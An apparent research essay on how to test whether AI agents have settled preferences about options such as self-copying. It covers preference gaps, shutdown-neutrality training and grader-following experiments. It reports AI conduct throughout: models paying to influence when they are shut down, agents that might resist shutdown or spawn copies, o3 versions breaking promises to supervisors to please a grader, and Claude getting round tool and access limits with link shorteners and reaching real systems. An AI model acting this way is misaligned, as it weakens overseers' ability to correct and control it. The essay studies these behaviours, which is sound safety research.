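A forced answer can also look like a preference when there is none. An agent with no view about copying still has to reply "A" or "B", and some small feature of the prompt may tip it the same way all 20 times. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing two abstract values. The models gave those answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Some models may have been avoiding commitment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps did this when it stayed neutral on 84% of Gu and colleagues' general questions but took sides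 in specific cases. Whether a model has no preference or is avoiding commitment, a test that allows only two answers records its reply as a preference.

The best evidence that a preference existed before the question was asked would be a successful prediction of the agent's choice. The developer would first measure how the agent weighs approval against savings in other tasks, such as booking travel or hiring contractors, without mentioning copies. Suppose approval is worth 1.5 on the utility scale and every 10% saved is worth 0.4. If copying saves 20%, its utility should be 0.7 lower than the list's (1.5 − 0.8), so the agent should choose the list about 76% of the time. It should switch to copying when the saving passes 37.5%.

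She would write these figures down before first describing copying to the agent. She would then ask about it in many fresh conversations, using several wordings and always stating all the relevant facts. If the results are near 76% under every wording and the switch comes near 37.5%, the way the agent already weighed approval and savings was enough to determine its answer. If it chooses the list 98% of the time under every wording, it may still have had a preference beforehand, but one that depends on something she left out, such as a dislike of controlling more computing power. If the results depend on the wording, as the second agent's do, the agent probably had no settled ranking beforehand.

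Ajayi and colleagues come closest to such a test. They fitted each model's choices on 80% of the pairings between steps and alternatives, and the fit predicted the remaining choices far better than it did when they shuffled the steps. But the 80% already included nearly every step and every alternative in other pairings. A harder test would leave out the top step of each ladder and predict the model's choices involving it from its choices on the six steps below.

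## Telling a missing preference from a tie or from noise

An agent that starts copies in half of its runs and buys from the approved list in the other half may be indifferent between the two options, or it may have no ranking of them. A single comparison can't distinguish these cases, but slightly improving one option can. An indifferent agent will then choose the improved option, while an agent with no ranking may go on choosing either.

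Economists define ties and missing preferences with the same relation. Let *X* ≽ *Y* mean that the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*. If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *X* both hold, the agent is indifferent, which is a tie. If only one holds, the agent prefers one option to the other. If neither holds, the agent has no preference between them and isn't indifferent either, which is called a gap. The completeness axiom rules out gaps by requiring at least one of the two to hold for every pair of options.

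### Parity and vagueness

Suppose someone can't say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the greater creative genius. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would be greater than Michelangelo. But this improved Mozart doesn't seem to be greater. So the original two aren't equal, and if neither is greater, none of the three standard relations holds between them. *Parity of Value* (2007) sets out this reasoning, which the philosopher Ruth Chang calls the small-improvement argument.

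Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such pairs are still comparable. Michelangelo is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Talentlessi could improve a little at a time until he was as good as Mozart. No single small improvement should make him incomparable with Michelangelo, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang concludes that comparable things can stand in a fourth relation, parity, in which neither is better and they aren't equal.

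Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that the step-by-step argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, the argument proves nothing. If it is precise, one of the small improvements may well change whether the options are comparable, and to assume that none does is to assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

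Philosophers such as John Broome think hard comparisons are cases of vagueness. On this view, it may be indeterminate whether Mozart was greater than Michelangelo, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Henrik Andersson, in *How It All Relates*, rejects one influential argument for this view but reaches a similar conclusion. He holds that one item is always better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other, though sometimes it is indeterminate which.

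If the purchasing agent has a stable gap in its preferences, it is false that it prefers copying and false that it prefers the list. If its preferences are indeterminate, neither claim is definitely true or definitely false, because different reasonable ways of making "prefers" precise give different answers. An agent that nearly always chooses the list under 11 paraphrases and copying under the other 9 fits this description, since the answer depends on how much each paraphrase counts. An agent that splits evenly under every paraphrase looks more like it has a gap or a tie.

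In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Johan Gustafsson discusses someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against a career in law. He argues that a standard argument in decision theory about rational preference depends on whether such preferences are incomplete or indeterminate. Choices alone can hardly distinguish incomplete preferences from indeterminate ones, or parity from plain incomparability, but they can show whether an even split is a tie.

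### Several utility functions that must agree

A single utility function can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of expected utility that does without completeness, and his correction of 1964 repaired one of its theorems. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, a set *U* of utility functions can represent them:

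*X* ≽ *Y* if and only if the expected value of *u*(*X*) is at least that of *u*(*Y*) for every *u* in *U*

The agent has a gap when one function in the set ranks *X* higher and another ranks *Y* higher. Suppose the purchasing agent has two utility functions. Both give one point for each per cent saved, but one gives 10 points for approval and the other gives 30:

| Option | Approval worth 10 | Approval worth 30 |
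|---|---|---|
| The list | 10 | 30 |
| The list with a 1% discount | 11 | 31 |
| Copying, saving 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Copying, saving 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Copying, saving 40% | 40 | 40 |

Both functions rank the list above copying that saves 5% and below copying that saves 40%. They disagree when copying saves between 10% and 30%, so the agent has a preference gap in that range. At 20%, a 1% discount on the list doesn't close the gap.

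### Improving one option slightly

Suppose an agent chooses A over B in half of its runs, and chooses A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A in 90% of them. For the purchasing agent, A could be the list, B copying that saves 20%, and A+ the list with a 1% discount. In the Thurstonian formula, with the square root again set to 1, the even split means A and B have equal utility, and the 90% means A+ has a utility 1.28 higher than A. If the even split is a tie with some noise, A+ also has a utility 1.28 higher than B, and the agent should choose it over B about 90% of the time. If the split comes from a missing preference, the agent should choose A+ over B only about half the time.

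Twenty runs are enough to tell a 90% win rate from a 50% one. If the developer calls it a tie whenever A+ wins at least 15 of them, she will mistake a gap for a tie about 2% of the time and a tie for a gap about 1% of the time. With ten runs and a cut-off of eight wins, these error rates rise to about 5% and 7%.

An experimenter needs more than 20 runs to establish that the agent chooses A and B equally often. If A wins 10 of 20 runs, its true win rate against B could still be as low as 27%, and A+ would then beat B only about 75% of the time even if the agent's preferences were complete. If A wins 50 of 100 runs, the predicted win rate for A+ against B under complete preferences narrows to between 85% and 94%.

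The 90% prediction also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. The agent may find it easier to compare two versions of the list than to compare the list with copying, because any misjudgement of what approval is worth affects both versions alike. If comparisons with copying are three times as noisy, a tie between A and B would lead A+ to beat B only 67% of the time, and the developer would need about 100 runs to distinguish that from 50%.

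Larger improvements help here. This table gives the share of runs in which the improved A should beat B, on the assumption that the gap, if there is one, closes after about six steps:

| Improvement to A | Tie, equal noise | Tie, triple noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (beats A 90% of the time) | 90% | 67% | about 50% |
| Two steps | 99% | 80% | about 50% |
| Four steps | over 99% | 96% | about 50% |
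| Eight steps | over 99% | over 99% | over 90% |

If two options are tied, the share of choices going to one of them starts to rise as soon as that option is improved, but if the preference is missing, the share stays level for a while before it climbs. That level doesn't have to be 50%, because an agent that doesn't rank the options may still choose one more often than the other.

Ajayi and colleagues ran something close to this test, using ladders of gradually improving outcomes. When Opus 4.6 chose between a step on a ladder and a fixed alternative, its choices barely changed as the steps improved. A missing preference would explain this if the choices were split about evenly at the bottom of the ladder. If they were already lopsided there, a strong preference would explain it just as well, so a developer should use only pairs that start near an even split.

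When the agent has to pick one option, a habit can make a missing preference look like a firm one. For example, an agent without a ranking might always keep the current arrangement. The developer can check for this by telling the agent in half the runs that copying is the current arrangement. Larger models tend to choose more decisively, but the check still matters for them because a decisive choice can come from habit. Letting the agent answer "no preference" also helps, but an indifferent agent could give that answer too, so she would still need to improve one of the options to tell indifference from a missing preference.

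### Whether gaps make an agent exploitable

Some theorists expect capable agents to have complete preferences because an agent with gaps could lose through a series of trades. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student, who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher, could repeatedly lose points this way. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls someone in that position a money pump.

Gaps create a weaker version of the problem. Suppose the purchasing agent has secured the list with a 1% discount. Someone offers it copying with a 20% saving instead, and since it doesn't rank the two, it may accept. Then someone offers it the list again, without the discount. It doesn't rank those two either, so it may accept again and end up with a worse version of what it had. Unlike the student, the agent didn't act on a preference in either trade, and it could have refused both.

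In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley points out that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions. The one against preference gaps assumes that an agent ignores the options it has already turned down. An agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it gave up earlier.

Sami Petersen developed this reply formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent looks ahead at the available plans and discards every plan that is worse than another by its own preferences. It picks freely among the rest, except that it avoids any plan that was worse than one available earlier. The purchasing agent would discard the plan of swapping to copying and back, because keeping the discount is better. Petersen proves that agents following the rule avoid sure losses, even under uncertainty. Gaps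 in an agent's preferences therefore don't have to make it exploitable, though his proof doesn't show that training will produce an agent that follows the rule.

A reader objected in the comments that such an agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. If the plan involves staying on, the agent will carry it out and may resist anyone who tries to stop it. Petersen stresses that other plans were equally permissible when the agent chose, but what the agent does afterwards matters more to someone trying to shut it down.

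### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley wants developers to create gaps in agents' preferences deliberately. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), he argues that ensuring agents never have the means to resist shutdown would be hard and would limit their usefulness, since the tools that make them useful also provide those means. He proposes changing their motives instead, so that they have preferences between trajectories (courses of events up to the moment of shutdown) only when these have the same length. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories".

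The condition requires preference gaps because ties would lead to preferences between trajectories of different lengths, which it forbids. Suppose a short trajectory can produce a report that scores 5 or 3, and a long one can produce a report that scores 9. If an agent prefers the short trajectory scoring 5 to the short one scoring 3, and is indifferent between the short one scoring 5 and the long one scoring 9, then to be consistent it must prefer the long one to the short one scoring 3.

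In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, makes an agent neutral about when it is shut down. A neutral agent won't accept a worse result at each possible shutdown time just to make one of those times more likely. Suppose an agent writing a brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. The agent can use some of its effort to make the late shutdown 75% likely, but the brief would then score only 1 after an early shutdown or 7 after a late one. Although this would raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, a neutral agent declines because the brief would score lower at both shutdown times.

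Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train this. The agent faces the same situation many times without remembering its earlier runs, and the reward shrinks for lengths that it has chosen too often. In run *i* the reward is

*r* = *λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c* is the agent's score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *a* is the number of times it has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *λ* is a constant below 1. Take two lengths, *λ* = 0.9, and an agent that chose the long trajectory in all of its first four runs. In the fifth run, a perfect score earns 0.81 if it chooses the long trajectory again and 1.23 if it chooses the short one. Since it can't remember which length is due, it does best by choosing at random between the lengths and then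 scoring as high as it can.

The first experiments used simple agents that collected coins in a small grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on many such grids and tested them on new ones. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths of time before shutdown, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. This is 1 for an even split between two lengths, 0.81 for a 75–25 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. The networks scored about 0.75, compared with 0 for networks trained in the ordinary way. They also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, while the ordinarily trained networks collected 64% to 67%.

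The team's early results for language models were less reliable, because the order of the options partly drove them. In October 2026 the team reported new experiments in an update of *Towards shutdownable agents*, with random option order and four larger models. The training prompts offered a choice of shutdown times and of better or worse work. This table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new method:

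| Model | Neutrality | Paid to influence shutdown | Paid when the gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 87% → 68% | 71% → 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 → 0.76 | 98% → 93% | 91% → 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 → 0.65 | 86% → 66% | 76% → 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 → 0.88 | 94% → 75% | 93% → 71% |

The neutrality scores come from kinds of tasks left out of training. With only eight answers to each prompt, even a model that chose perfectly at random would average about 0.90. The neutrality scores are also evidence of gaps rather than ties, because the prompts paired early and late shutdown with many different scores, and a tie could hold for only some of those pairings.

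Several results count against the possibility that the training just made the models' choices more random. When influencing shutdown improved the score at one time without lowering it at the other, the models still chose to influence it in 95% to 100% of answers. Noise could only push the rate of choosing to influence shutdown towards 50%, but the rates for Qwen3-14B and Granite 4.2 8B fell below 50% when the gain was small. Raising Qwen3-14B's temperature to 1.6 without the training changed its choices about shutdown by at most about two percentage points.

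Still, all four models kept paying to influence shutdown in most cases in the main test. They also did so more often when the gain was larger, although the size of the gain shouldn't matter under POST. The training seems to have weakened their preference for a higher expected score without removing it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a truly neutral agent would give up too much. He compares it to someone who decides not to pay taxes because he will be better off whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. The agent does its best for each length of time it might have but ignores its influence on which length it gets. Even if pressing a button would give it time to collect far more coins, it presses the button only half the time, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure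 of usefulness leaves out this loss. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful because they act roughly like agents that are certain they can't affect when shutdown happens.

### Whether a trained gap extends to a new option

The experiments show that a gap in preferences can extend beyond the training examples, at least in part. The models trained only on choices whose results were certain, but the training also changed how they chose when they could alter the chances of shutdown. The gap depends on the length of the trajectory, so it should extend to any new option whose length the agent can recognise. However, every prompt in the experiments stated the shutdown times outright.

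Self-copying makes it unclear when an agent's trajectory ends. If developers shut down the purchasing agent while its copies carry on bargaining, its trajectory could end at the shutdown or continue until the copies stop. In training, the agent and its activity always ended together, so the training results fit a preference gap defined by either endpoint. An agent that counts only its own running time could treat copying as having no effect on trajectory length, and the gap would then not stop it from preferring to copy itself.

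In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, a reader raised a similar worry about agents that create other agents. One of the team replied that POST alone doesn't rule this out, because an agent would create others if this improved its results at every possible trajectory length. But exact copies would share its neutrality, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them, so people would probably notice.

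A new option can also settle a choice that a gap had left open. Petersen extends his rule to agents that discover options they had not known about, so that they never take anything worse than what they knowingly gave up. Suppose the purchasing agent turns down the list with a 1% discount in favour of copying, and then unexpectedly gets an offer of the list without the discount. The agent doesn't rank this offer against copying, but it must stick with copying because it has already given up a better version of the offer. Anyone who saw only this last choice would think the agent preferred copying.

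Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but never two from different classes. Petersen proves that the choice between the best options of the different classes then stays open, however many options appear. An agent that fully satisfied POST and could rank all trajectories of the same length would meet this condition, because each length would form a class.

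The purchasing agent with two utility functions doesn't meet the theorem's condition. It can compare the list with copying that saves 5%, and copying that saves 5% with copying that saves 20%, but not the list with copying that saves 20%. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this missing preference, and a large enough saving would give the agent a preference anyway.

To test whether a trained preference gap between early and late shutdown extends to copying, a developer could leave copies out of the training, then offer the agent the same choice in cases where copies sometimes outlive it. She would then improve one option in steps, as in the small-improvement test. If the improvements don't change how often the agent picks each option when it works alone, but make it pick the improved option more often when copies are available, the gap didn't extend to copying.

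## Testing whether a system cares about outcomes or about kinds of action

Whether a trained gap covers copying depends on exactly what the agent learned, and the same is true of any trained motive. An outcome-directed agent scores the results of its actions, so it can rank a new option once it can predict the results. An agent with an action-type motive responds to the kind of action. If it has learned to ask before spending, for example, it can rank a new option only after deciding whether the option counts as spending.

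### How far each motive reaches

Suppose that during training the purchasing agent can either place an order immediately or ask the user first. An order is worth $100 to the firm if it goes through. Asking causes a delay that costs $5, and the firm cancels 20% of the orders that the agent places without asking. An agent that cares only about value to the firm calculates that asking is worth $95 and not asking is worth $80, so it asks. An agent that has learned to ask before spending money also asks, so the two agents have identical training records.

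After the upgrade, copies could bargain for a deal worth $140, and nobody checks whether the agent had permission to start them. If the agent asks, the user refuses half the time, and the agent then has to buy from the list for the usual $100. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 140 + 0.5 × 100 − 5 = $115.

| Agent | How it judges copying | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-directed | $140 if it starts copies at once, $115 if it asks | Starts copies |
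| Action-type, classes copying as spending | The copies run on machines the user pays for, so the rule applies | Asks |
| Action-type, classes copying as bargaining | It has always bargained without asking, so the rule doesn't apply | Depends on its other motives |

The outcome-directed agent isn't always the riskier one. If it also counted the user's annoyance at unapproved copies as a $50 loss, starting them at once would be worth only $90, so it would ask first.

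Nearly every option has results, so an outcome-directed motive extends to nearly every option. It can still fail to rank them stably. De Blanc's corridor agent lost part of its ranking when its model of the world changed, and if an agent's forecasts about copying depend on who describes it, its ranking will too.

A motive about kinds of action settles preferences less completely than one about outcomes. A motive about spending, for example, settles the options that clearly are or clearly aren't spending and leaves the borderline ones open. If the agent would classify copying as spending however the option was presented, it already has a determinate preference. If the wording of the tool's manual could change the classification, the preference forms only when the agent encounters the option, as the constructed-preference account holds. A catch-all rule against unlisted actions is an exception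 to this pattern.

The word "outcome" is best kept for what is true after the agent acts, however the agent brought it about. Dietrich and List's model would allow "the agent asked first" to count as part of the outcome, since it treats properties of an act and properties of its result alike. That would erase the distinction between outcomes and kinds of action, but the agent would still have to predict what an act will lead to and classify the act itself, and it can get either wrong.

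### Why training can strengthen both motives equally

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that makes highly scored behaviour more likely, can strengthen things that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

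change in share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose the purchasing agent asks first in half of its training runs, and training scales the share of each kind of run in proportion to its reward. Runs with asking earn 95 on average and runs without it earn 80. The covariance between asking and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = 3.75. Dividing this by the average reward of 87.5 gives about 0.04, so the share of runs with asking rises from 50% to about 54%.

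The reward depends only on what the agent did. Wanting to protect the firm's money and wanting to ask before spending both make the agent ask, so they have the same covariance with reward, and training strengthens them equally if they start out equally common. Which one dominates depends on other things, such as how often the model reasoned in each way before this training.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* also reports an experiment on a policy small enough for everything to be calculated exactly. Some of the policy's actions had a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait became more common during training when it tended to occur with good actions, and rarer when it tended to occur with bad ones.

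*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The agent learned to run to the right instead. The two behaviors looked the same as long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, but when the coin was somewhere else, the agent ran past it.

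This was a simple agent in a single game, and it never had to consider an option it couldn't represent. Like the purchasing agent's past orders, its training record didn't settle what it would do once two things that had always occurred together were separated, but it still had a definite disposition. Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing an outcome, reaching the far wall, or just had a habit of running right. A level that starts at the right and ends at the left would distinguish these possibilities.

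### Whether networks contain goals at all

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) defend goal reductionism. On this view, a network learns many habits that particular contexts trigger, and saying that it has a goal is a compact way to describe the resulting behaviour. They reject "goal realism", the view that goals exist inside a system and explain its behaviour. If they are right, a network can be described as having outcome-directed motives even though no part of it holds the goal.

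*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes an example of such a habit from the AI researcher Alex Turner, in which a robot grabs whenever its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. This robot might clean a street as well as one that wanted the street clean, but the habit would give it no reason to accept or refuse a chance to put out more bins.

Belrose and Pope reply to an argument that the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had examined. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training for ulterior reasons, because many different goals could lead a model to do this and only a few would lead it to behave well sincerely. They object that the same reasoning predicts that networks never generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition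 problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 gets the others wrong, yet networks trained this way do generalise.

Turner makes the same objection and adds that a sound version of the argument would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weights leads to scheming, which nobody knows how to do. Many motives fit the purchasing agent's past orders, but training doesn't produce one of them at random. The fact that those orders don't settle the question about copying is therefore no reason to treat every answer as equally likely.

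Carlsmith also describes a picture in which a model has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this because it would be wasteful. The network would have to keep information useful only for goals it doesn't have, and it would lack shortcuts suited to its actual tasks.

They add that even knowing a system's explicit objective may not help much in predicting its behavior. In their example, a hospital's planning system has a language model propose operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considers enough plans, they expect it to find ones that fool the scorer, such as having staff clean the operating room endlessly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because the scorer learned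 from ordinary plans and wouldn't rate blackmail as especially safe.

A purchasing agent built this way might give copying a high score but never start copies, because nothing in it proposes them. It would have a determinate preference for copying that shows only when someone else mentions the option. To predict its behavior, a developer has to know which options it will generate as well as how it will rank them.

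Belrose and Pope's last argument draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all such dots are flies, either aim feeds the frog equally well, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in denying that the frog has an inner goal with such exact content. In their view, evolution and training only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

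That helps little with copying, which the purchasing agent did not encounter in training. And however we describe the frog's goal, we can still ask the straightforward question of what it would do if someone threw it a black pellet.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth agrees that the counting argument fails in the form Belrose and Pope attack, but he thinks a better version works. Networks generalise because training favours compact solutions over long lists of special cases. He expects training to favour general-purpose search, a procedure that can solve any problem in a broad class whatever the goal, for the same reason. People tackle large, unfamiliar problems by splitting them into smaller ones and applying the same procedure to each. He also points out that a system shaped as a whole can still end up with separate parts, as living organisms did.

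Wentworth admitted that nobody can yet define general-purpose search rigorously. He doubted, with low confidence, that current kinds of network favour it internally, and he thought goal reductionism was probably mostly true of language models, though false of people. The two sides therefore disagreed less about language models than about possible later systems. Wentworth also noted that a language model can search in its written output by imitating someone who thinks aloud. This worked poorly in 2024, but reasoning models now do it routinely, so a system may do a good deal of outcome-directed planning in text even if its weights encode only habits.

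The dispute affects what a developer should expect before testing. If the purchasing agent is a collection of habits, only some of them will extend to copying, depending on what triggers them. If it searches for whatever best serves a goal, it will rank copying as soon as the search finds it.

### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's work. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend acts the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

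Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. The earlier version broke the promise in 40% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and in 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The researchers prefer to measure the difference between the two conditions in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], because log-odds don't level off near 0% and 100%. By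 that measure, the difference grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

They repeated the procedure with programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its leanings changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and EU law.

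The quotation marks are the more interesting result for new options. They don't affect whether a program works, and the documents described only what the grader rewarded, without showing any model acting on it. A general motive plus a new belief was enough to produce a preference. This supports the dispositional account only partly, because the model could already represent quotation marks and only their connection to reward was new.

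If the purchasing agent had this motive, it would start copies when it believed a grader was scoring savings and ask first when it believed the grader was scoring permission. If it believed there was no grader, the motive wouldn't favor either action. The experiment also doesn't establish that the motive is outcome-directed. The model may have been pursuing a high score, or it may have picked up a habit of doing whatever graders like. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other aim.

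In another experiment, training the model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests made it more responsive to the grader, even in choices that involved no cheating. The average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

One reason for caution is that, on the earlier version of o3, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its starting rate, probably because they brought honesty to mind. The researchers also stress that a model may attend to graders in coding tasks but ignore them in conversation. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may require more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received, or it may depend on details of o3's training.

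Turner had written that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks reward. The later o3 versions look like a counterexample, since some of their written reasoning is about satisfying the grader. But he is still right that reward is a signal that controls how strongly training reinforces whatever produced an action, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a given model has come to pursue it.

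### Why varied training may widen a motive's reach

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a developer is limited to 10,000 training runs. If all of them are paper orders, every run can reward both the habit of asking before spending and the strategy of working out what the grader scores. If she instead spreads the runs evenly over 100 kinds of task, of which five involve spending, only 500 runs can reward the habit, while all 10,000 can still reward the strategy.

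*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Even if a model seldom reasons about reward at first, enough variety in training lets that reasoning take over. The boundary between cases where it takes over and cases where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the reasoning's initial frequency requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

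If the prediction is right, developers who train on more kinds of task should get models whose motives already cover options the models have never encountered. Those motives need not be bad. For example, "Do what the user would approve of" also works across environments if the graders reward it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* discusses motives of this general sort, which stay the same from one environment to the next. A developer could therefore have good reason to think that the purchasing agent has a determinate preference about copying without knowing whether the agent favors or opposes it.

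It is also debatable whether reinforcement learning favours outcome-directed motives in particular. In a discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argues that it does because it rewards outcomes, and so strengthens reasoning that is good at achieving them. Another replies that people usually design the reward this way but could make it depend on the means as well. For example, the firm could reward a cheap order only if the agent had asked first. The agent would certainly ask more often, but an agent that cared only about its score would do so too, so the new reward would not distinguish the motives either.

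### Claude and the limits on its tools

Researchers built the situations that the models in these experiments faced. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions Claude took on real websites. In some cases it worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

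Like the purchasing agent's copies, the link shorteners offered a way to finish the job that the limits had not blocked. If Claude had preferred stopping to any way of getting around a limit, it would not have used them. It may have cared about completing the task and treated the limit as an obstacle, or it may have learned to respect limits without classing a link shortener as a way of breaching one. Its actions would look the same in either case. A collection of incidents also can't show how often Claude met a limit and stopped.

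A month earlier, Anthropic had published a closer study of more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises they had been told were simulated. The researchers edited the evidence available to the models and reran them from partway through the incidents. One model went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that it had no authorisation. So it did respond to evidence about authorisation, although it had almost never checked whether it was authorised.

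Another model acknowledged more risk of real harm as evidence mounted that it was not in a simulation, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the exercise, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning. The result suggests that a model's wish to complete a task can affect how it judges its situation. If so, a motive concerning kinds of action may stop guiding the model exactly when following it would mean abandoning the task.

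### A test that separates the two motives

To find out which motive the purchasing agent has, a developer can hold the outcome fixed and vary the kind of action, then do the reverse. She first offers it two ways to place the same order, with and without asking. She states that price, delivery time and the firm's response will be identical. Next she offers pairs in which both options involve asking, or neither does, and only the saving differs. Finally she sets the two against each other:

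| Choice | Purely outcome-directed agent | Purely action-type agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same result, with or without asking | Either | Asks |
| Both with asking, different savings | Larger saving | Either |
| Asking, or a larger saving without asking | Larger saving | Asks |

Most agents will probably fall between these columns. One that weighs both considerations might follow a formula such as

ln[*P*(ask) / *P*(not ask)] = *a* − *b* × *s*

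where *s* is the extra saving from not asking, in percentage points, *a* is the pull of asking and *b* is the pull of each point saved. A purely outcome-directed agent has *a* = 0 and a purely action-type agent has *b* = 0. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.1, the agent asks in 88% of runs when nothing is at stake, in 50% when not asking saves 20%, and in 12% when it saves 40%.

Mixed motives can take another form that looks the same at first. Suppose the agent follows the rule strictly in 76% of runs and considers only results in the other 24%, perhaps because the rule depends on a cue that isn't always there. When the results are equal, it asks in all of the rule-following runs and about half of the rest, which again comes to 88%. But when not asking saves 40%, it still asks in 76% of runs. A developer who tests only cases with equal results can't tell whether large enough savings would outweigh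 the agent's rule or whether the agent follows the rule strictly but only in some runs. To distinguish the two, she needs to test cases where not asking saves a lot. To find the missing cue, she needs to compare the runs in which the agent asked with those in which it didn't.

The test also fails if the agent doesn't believe that the results are equal. The firm cancelled a fifth of its unapproved orders in training, so the agent may keep asking for approval to avoid a cancellation, even when it is told that the results are equal. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating beliefs in the prompt partly for this reason and partly because a capable model may take such a statement as a sign that it is being tested. The developer could use their method to train two copies of the agent on different documents about the firm. The first copy would learn that the firm cancels every unapproved order, and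 the second that it honours them all. If the second copy asks much less often, the agent was asking because of the results.

Both sets of documents should state that the firm wants its agents to ask. Otherwise, even an agent that asks out of respect for the firm's wishes could reasonably infer from the lenient policy that nobody minds if it doesn't, and it would also stop asking. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership changed its programming style after reading that EU law favoured another one, because it concluded that the leadership agreed with EU law.

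If the agent has an action-type motive, even a clear result for ordinary orders doesn't show what it would do about copying, because that depends on how it classes copying. So the developer should describe copying in two ways, once as renting machine time and once as bringing in more negotiators, and state the same costs, savings and permissions in both. An outcome-directed agent should make the same choice under both descriptions. If the agent asks first under only one description, it has a rule about spending but no settled view on whether the rule covers copying.

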